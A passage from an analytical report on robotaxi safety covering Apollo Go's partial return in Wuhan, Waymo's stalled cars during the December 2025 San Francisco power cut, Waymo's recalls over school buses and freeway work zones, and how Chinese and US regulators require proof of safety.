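Residents began seeing Apollo Go's cars on Wuhan's roads again in early July, some of them with safety drivers. In August, people posted that they could order rides in outlying districts. FintecDaily reported that riders completed trips in the city's economic development zone, but that in Caidian district the app took orders and no car came for a long time.

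In November, however, local officials told a resident that Apollo Go was road-testing in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). Huxiu also reported that some areas had gradually resumed service.

These descriptions most likely refer to the same small service. Robotaxi companies in China typically move from testing to carrying passengers and only later to full commercial operation, so the August passengers may have ridden in cars that officials still classed as testing. New terms that Apollo Go added to its app on 18 August fit this explanation because they describe the technology as still being tested and verified. The terms also list network and power failures as risks that passengers accept when they order. Alternatively, the August service may have shrunk again by November. Either way, Apollo Go had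 not restored its full commercial service in Wuhan almost eight months after the stoppage.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked early in the power cut. By evening requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, a Waymo product director told the city's supervisors, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

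Such a system can overload quickly when cars need help more often. Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, 14 assistants can keep up. If each car sends one every five minutes, the company needs 160 assistants. With fewer, the queue grows and the waiting cars stay stopped in the road.

Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The higher figure almost certainly counts stops instead of cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, or about two per car.

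People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

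Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative said at a conference held by the utilities regulator in January that the company's cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". That seems fair as a count, but it gives little indication of the harm a delayed ambulance can cause.

Waymo published *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) three days after the power cut, blaming the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. It said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Its remedy, according to Smart Cities Dive, was a software update to make the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", better emergency procedures and new training for first responders.

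The update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it is less clear that it would help in an emergency that confuses the cars in some other way. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a failure like this, regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

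Koopman also told Fortune in 2025 that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That is mostly right, although making the cars wait for an answer was a software design choice.

### Is stopping the safe thing to do?

After the Wuhan stoppage, an industry insider told the news outlet The Paper that the cars had probably run into something unexpected and triggered a safety check, and that stopping was a deliberate measure to protect people. The insider compared the stoppage to what Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

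There is a good argument for having a single car stop when it fails. If the system can't tell what is around it, or has lost a connection it relies on, driving on could kill someone, and a stationary car usually does less damage than a moving one. This is why engineers design Level 4 systems to stop.

Where the car stops matters, however. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A traffic lane on an elevated ring road is among the worst places to stop, and a car whose sensors and steering still work should be able to leave it without help. A new Chinese standard takes a similar approach to lost communications.

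Traffic can flow around one stopped car, but a hundred can block alternative routes, overload the support line and delay the crews sent to remove them. Smith, writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam requires moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

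"If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Ambulances and fire engines most need clear roads during power cuts and earthquakes. So although stopping is a sensible response to a fault in one car, a company can't assume it is safe when the whole fleet does it.

### Waymo's recalls

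Waymo's other failures involved cars that kept going when they should have stopped. It has filed four recalls for such faults since December 2025.

| Fault | Recall filed | Cars | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Complete by 17 November 2025 | More incidents; federal query opened 6 November 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Restrictions and corrective actions | Three cars entered another closure on 5 November |
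| Driving in closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development | No driverless freeway service |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Complete on 6 November 2026 | – |

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its system already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

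Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the fault in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It did not decide to file a recall until December, after the updates were complete. The recall made the fault public but did not test whether the remedy worked.

More incidents followed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigator NTSB, gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up pupils, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November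 update probably could not have prevented this incident, because the mistake was the assistant's.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Austin's school district had already documented 19 school bus safety violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

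The total that NHTSA counted is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), and a query is not a finding of fault. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is mildly encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

### Freeway closures

On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides and filed a recall in June, describing more than a dozen such incidents. Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

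The problem recurred within four months. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman attributed the ban to "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were working, despite the earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

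Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states to evaluate its performance, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Waymo's low injury rate, which it often cites in response to criticism, is largely irrelevant here because the company's human benchmark excludes freeways. The DMV also had good reason not to wait for an injury, because a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people, and Waymo's first attempt to prevent this had failed.

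Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly obstructed the officer, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described the fault as a failure to stay stopped. It therefore resembles the school-bus fault, in which the cars also stopped correctly and then set off too soon.

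At the end of November, the remedy for closed lanes was unfinished and California's ban was still in force. The DMV has given no date for lifting it.

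## What must an operator prove to regulators in China and in the United States?

Waymo drives in California under a state permit, so the state could bar it from freeways within a week. Permits also let a regulator ask for proof of safety before a company deploys its cars. From July 2027, a company that wants Chinese national approval for a new Level 3 or Level 4 model will have to submit a safety case. US federal law, by contrast, doesn't require a company to prove in advance that its automated driving system drives well.

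### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim about safety, evidence such as test results and design analyses, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The China Securities Journal's *告别单一里程竞赛* (2026) gives the example of a company claiming that its car can detect a stationary obstacle on a motorway at night. The company would have to explain how the sensors do this, list the light and weather conditions it simulated, and supply results from tracks and roads. Its total distance driven would be only one item of evidence.

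"The service is acceptably safe" is too broad to test, so engineers split it into narrower claims until they can test each one. One of these might be "the car stays safe when it loses its connection", which has to cover the support centre as well as the car. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a French transport ministry document, likewise requires the safety demonstration to include remote intervention if the system relies on it to operate safely.

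| Narrower claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car quickly notices that the link has failed | Track tests in which engineers cut, slow or jam the signal | When the link is slow but not dead, the car keeps waiting for an answer |
| It can then reach a safe place by itself | Simulated failures on every road in the operating domain, some repeated on real roads | On one elevated road, the car stops in a fast lane |
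| This still works if the whole fleet loses the link | Simulations of the fleet and drills at the support centre | Stopped cars block each other's way out |
| Passengers and police can get help | Timed calls and recovery drills | Callers wait half an hour |

The argument is that a lost link is dangerous only if the car doesn't notice, has nowhere safe to go, gets in the way of others or leaves people without help. A critic can accept all the evidence and still dispute this argument, for example because it leaves out the case where a car loses its link while a remote driver is steering it. That case matters for Apollo Go.

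The number of tests matters too. Suppose engineers cut the link 300 times at random places and the car reaches a safe spot every time. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to deaths, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a network fault that hit 1,000 cars at once could leave about ten of them somewhere dangerous.

If ifeng's unsourced explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is right, Apollo Go's cars detected the lost link but did not reach a safe place. Baidu could respond by changing the software, or by narrowing its safety claim and keeping the cars off elevated roads until it has better evidence. Its 240 million driverless km would be weak evidence that the cars handle a lost link safely, because the link was presumably working for nearly all of that distance.

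### What the companies have published

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo set out how it argues that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's hardware and design, its driving behaviour or the way the company runs the service. Reviewers then check whether the argument is sound and the evidence is good enough to support it.

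This lets outsiders judge whether Waymo asks sensible questions, but not whether its answers are good, because the full safety case and its evidence are not public. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has reportedly audited Waymo's safety-case programme and its remote assistance. Auditing a process is useful but can't guarantee its results. Waymo's release process let through the August 2025 software change that led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

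Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do not appear to have published anything as detailed, though Pony.ai has made some claims that would belong in a safety case. It told the China Securities Journal that its newest heavy truck has backups for braking, steering, power, communications, perception and computing, and can still drive itself to a safe area if the main system fails. This claim is about trucks, although the company says they share more than 80% of their core driving abilities with its robotaxis. Pony.ai gave no test results to support the claim.

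### How Chinese cities grant permits

National rules from 2021 set the framework for road tests and demonstration services, and cities decide who may drive where. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), a draft from the city of Xiamen, divides the work among three agencies. The industry bureau checks the vehicle's national approval status, the transport bureau oversees paid services, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle crashes. Their national counterparts are the ministries for industry, transport and public security.

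Companies remove the safety driver in stages as they move from road tests to demonstrations with people or goods on board, and then to paid rides. The most detailed overview is *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose author used language models to compile it and warns that it is not authoritative. It gives these thresholds for Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen:

- 15,000 km of local road tests before the first activity with an empty driver's seat, which up to five matching cars can share
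- 8,000 km of driverless road tests before the first driverless demonstration
- 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration by each car before it joins a commercial pilot

These distances can expose a very bad system but provide little evidence about crash risk. If Waymo's American benchmark is a reasonable proxy, a system with ten times the injury-crash rate of human drivers would have about a 70% chance of driving 15,000 km without an injury crash. The thresholds make more sense as a way to limit how many people an untried system can endanger.

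Jiangmen, also in Guangdong province, sets requirements for both companies and their cars. Before running a paid pilot, a company must have completed at least 200,000 km of road tests and 100,000 km of demonstrations. For a passenger service, it must also have carried at least 10,000 passengers. Its cars must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if communications fail.

Shanghai's new rules, in force since 30 October 2026, deal more directly with what went wrong in Wuhan. If a driverless car in a test or demonstration can't continue, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Each car needs its own remote safety officer unless the city lets one officer watch up to three. At three cars per officer, the 829 Waymo cars that drove in San Francisco's blackout area would have needed at least 277 officers.

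Shanghai also requires a company to suspend the relevant activities after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, and to report the crash within 24 hours. These requirements are reasonable for a small test fleet but would be hard to apply to a large service. At its national crash rate, Waymo would have about 22 injury crashes over the distance it drove in California in the third quarter, or about one every four days.

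Shenzhen's revised regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026, clear the way for driverless taxis across the city, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

### China's first mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking.

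According to the industry ministry's statement on the standard, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. This requirement is stricter than the human benchmarks that Waymo and the insurance institute use, which include drunk and distracted drivers.

It is unclear how much higher, because the standard gives no number. The China Securities Journal notes that a company's choice of driving data, and the weight it gives to each risky situation, could change the result. If attentive drivers had half the average injury-crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. If they had only a sixth of the average rate, Waymo would narrowly fail.

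The standard sets up three checks:

- **Company safety management.** Inspectors examine how the manufacturer sets safety policy, manages risk, checks its own work and makes improvements, from design until after the cars are on the road.
- **The safety case.** They check whether it is complete and holds up. The manufacturer must submit it before launching a model, and a 17-page appendix sets out what goes in it, according to Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*.
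- **Confirmation tests.** An outside laboratory tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

No check requires a minimum distance driven or a particular sensor. A company can leave out lidar, but must explain what its sensors can and can't detect and what the car does when they age or get blocked. This is a sensible change from counting kilometres, though cities still count them when granting permits.

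Some of the companies that must meet the rules also helped to write them. Chi (2026), in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, lists a Baidu Apollo company among the drafters, along with 18 carmakers. Units of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide helped to draft Beijing's specification for track tests, according to 北京市市场监督管理局's drafting notes. The draft specification includes tests of minimal-risk behaviour and of communication between car and cloud. Regulators need the companies' expertise, but their role in the drafting is a good reason to have outsiders check whether the tests are hard enough.

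#### Can a car depend on remote help?

Under the June draft, a Level 4 system could not rely on remote assistance to do the driving, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). If communications became unstable or remote assistance failed, the car's own system had to respond reasonably, ifeng reported.

The final standard probably kept the draft's rule on remote assistance, since TechNode lists that among the final text's subjects, but the exact wording may have changed. The ministry's statement on the final standard covers when a car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out, but doesn't mention remote assistance.

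Such a rule still allows remote staff to advise a car, as long as the car's safety doesn't depend on receiving that advice. Remote driving is harder to reconcile with the rule, because a person elsewhere is then driving the car.

A car can stop in its lane by itself, so unless the standard's wording excludes that as a reasonable response, a company might argue that the Wuhan cars complied.

#### What happens to robotaxis already in service?

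Under the draft, new models must comply from 1 July 2027 and already approved models from 1 August 2028. These dates apply to national product approval, whereas robotaxis in China have mostly developed under city permits for tests and demonstrations. The first national approvals for automated driving came only in December 2025, for two Level 3 passenger cars.

The deadlines therefore may not apply directly to many of today's robotaxis. Cities could close that gap by requiring robotaxis to be in the national product catalogue. Shanghai already requires this for cars in full commercial service, so the standard should eventually apply to them. Without such a requirement, a company could keep running a large fleet under demonstration permits without passing the new checks.

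#### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, UN bodies approved two versions of a regulation on automated driving. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes China and the United States. The other, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement that neither country has joined.

The global regulation doesn't automatically become law anywhere. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a country that voted for it must put it through its domestic process but can still decide not to adopt it. China's ministry says its standard matches the regulation's core technical requirements and adds detail on Level 3 and Level 4, informing users, and test scenarios. A company should therefore be able to use much of the same evidence for both, but passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

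### The American system

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover brakes, lights, crash protection and the like, but not how well an automated driving system drives. A company can therefore fit such a system to an ordinary car without asking NHTSA to approve it. If a safety defect appears later, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, though companies usually file one before being ordered to, as Waymo did.

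The federal standards matter more for cars without a steering wheel or pedals, because some of them assume a human driver. In July 2026, regulators were considering dropping the steering-wheel requirements for fully driverless vehicles, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026). This would make purpose-built robotaxis easier to sell, but wouldn't add any test of their driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case.

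US states decide whether and how driverless cars may use their roads, and California is among the strictest. Its DMV has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company must describe its operating domain, certify that the car can reach a minimal risk condition, and explain how police and firefighters should deal with the car. To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the utilities regulator, which asks for a passenger safety plan.

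The stages resemble China's, but the DMV relies mostly on documents and certifications from the company and does not run its own driving test. The revised rules it proposed in April 2025 included a safety-case requirement.

Regulators can approve a robotaxi service shortly before it fails. In August 2023 the utilities regulator let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. About three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

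### How the two systems compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators check before deployment | City tests and distance thresholds; from July 2027, also safety management, a safety case and confirmation tests for new models | No federal check of driving ability; permit documents and test history in California |
| Who checks | City bureaus, the industry ministry and outside laboratories | The company itself under federal law; two state agencies in California |
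| What the public can see | The rules, but generally not safety cases or crash reports | Crash reports, recalls and some state filings, but not full safety cases |
| How fast service can stop | Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day; news of the national permit freeze came four weeks later | California's freeway ban took effect six days after cars entered a closure; recalls can take months |

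China will soon check more before robotaxis are deployed, but the American public can see more about how they perform once they are on the road. Even basic Chinese totals are hard to reconcile. Chi gives an official nationwide figure of more than 220 million km of automated-driving tests, while Baidu claims that Apollo Go alone had driven 350 million km by about the same time. The official figure may leave out passenger services or driving abroad.

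A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would also give authorities clearer power to suspend or ban the use of a risky system and order recalls. It would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving, unless that company can prove that the system was not to blame. In California, police have been able to send notices of such violations to the company since July 2026.

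### Should proof come before or after deployment?

The argument for prior approval is that some failures are too serious to discover only after the cars are in service. Before a company puts a hundred cars on a ring road, a regulator can ask what happens if the network fails, and the company may find the weakness itself when it has to write down an answer.

The main objection is that approval applies to a system that will soon change. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update made years after it began carrying passengers. China addresses this by reviewing the evidence again when the software changes, and Shanghai requires its officials to approve updates to cars in paid demonstration services. But these reviews can delay repairs. Waymo updated every affected car in under two weeks. If officials had needed another month to review the update, the cars would have had to stay off the road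 or keep driving with a known fault.

People who prefer to correct problems after deployment can point out that the best evidence comes from real service. No track test could have produced Waymo's injury record, and a company barred from the roads until it had such a record could never get one. China and California both partly solve this problem by letting companies start small and expand as results come in.

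However, other road users bear the risk while the company learns, and most of them never agreed to it. Correcting a fault also depends on someone noticing it and on the remedy working. For example, Waymo's first remedy for freeway work zones failed within months.

The choice between monitoring and advance testing depends on the fault. Ordinary injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a problem even in a modest fleet, so it makes sense to rely heavily on monitoring for them. A lost connection can stop every car at once, and engineers can easily test for it by switching off the link, so a company should have to pass that test before it removes the safety driver.
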